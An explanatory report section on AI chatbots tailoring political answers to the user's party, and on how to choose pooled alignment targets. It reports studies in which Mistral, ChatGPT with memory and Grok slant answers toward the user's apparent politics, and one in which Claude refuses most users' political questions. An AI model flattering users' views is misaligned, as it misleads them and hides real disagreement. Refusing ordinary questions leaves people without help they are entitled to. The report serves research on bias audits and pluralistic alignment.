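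### One model with two sets of answers

A company with a mixed audience can also satisfy both sides by giving them different answers. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback in which every prompt included the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. The results for GPT-OSS depended on the wording of the prompt.

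Mistral had diverged least and Qwen most when their copies had separate audiences. Tailoring may therefore be an alternative to divergence, although one run per model is not enough to establish that. Tailoring would reduce the pressure on users to switch models, but it would also hide the political separation inside private conversations.

Deployed chatbots can already give different audiences different answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never recommended how to vote, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. These results are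 preliminary, and they don't show whether ChatGPT learned to do this from user feedback.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in the politics they revealed through small talk. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to answer most users and engaged more with conservatives, but did not adopt their views.

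When models tailor their answers to the user, it is harder to measure whether they are drifting apart. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person who seems to be asking. To separate this adaptation from real differences between models, an audit would have to vary the apparent user as well as the model.

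### Who decides what the shared model should learn?

Pooling makes models agree with one another, but not necessarily with their users. Because training tends to follow the majority, as in the earlier poem example, pooling could leave a minority with no model that reflects its view. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that pooling does not settle whose preferences define the shared target.

The result depends on whose feedback is pooled. If companies combined every rating they received, ChatGPT's users would far outweigh Grok's, and frequent raters would outweigh everyone else. Giving each party equal weight would avoid this but leave out people who support neither. A representative national survey would include them, but one country's views would be an odd target for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. Törnberg and colleagues argue that market share and engineering convenience shouldn't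 decide the matter by default. They call for transparent procedures, independent oversight and public participation, including ways to contest the result.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes whose judgements count from what a model should do when those people disagree. It describes three aims for handling disagreement. A model asked whether to raise the minimum wage could set out the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), argue from a perspective the user requests (steerable pluralism), or give each answer in proportion to the share of the chosen population that holds it (distributional pluralism). The first two don't require the people giving feedback to settle on a single preferred answer.

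*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out a weakness in the third aim, which is that no user sees the whole distribution of answers. A chatbot that told every Democrat what most Democrats think, and every Republican what most Republicans think, could come close to matching the population while showing each person only their own side. The paper proposes checking instead whether a model keeps disagreement visible when a user pushes back.

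Others reject starting from an average at all. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should first set non-negotiable minimum standards, even though these rule out many preferences people actually have. Such standards could protect a minority from a hostile majority, but someone still has to write them. The paper cites a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards.

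*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes work in which AI helps groups deliberate and reach shared positions. A model trained on those positions would be aimed at what people think after hearing one another, whereas pooled ratings combine opinions formed separately. But deliberation takes far more time than giving a thumbs-up, so the problem of who takes part would probably get worse.

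Letting models differ could also have benefits. Andrew Hall, interviewed by Stanford Graduate School of Business, says that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would be dictating values to everyone and users would feel less coerced. He also worries about people hearing only what they already believe. His argument depends on users knowing what they are choosing, and a company could tell them by publishing its model's intended politics. If a model had drifted towards its audience through feedback, users would have no such description of the drift unless the company had tested for it.
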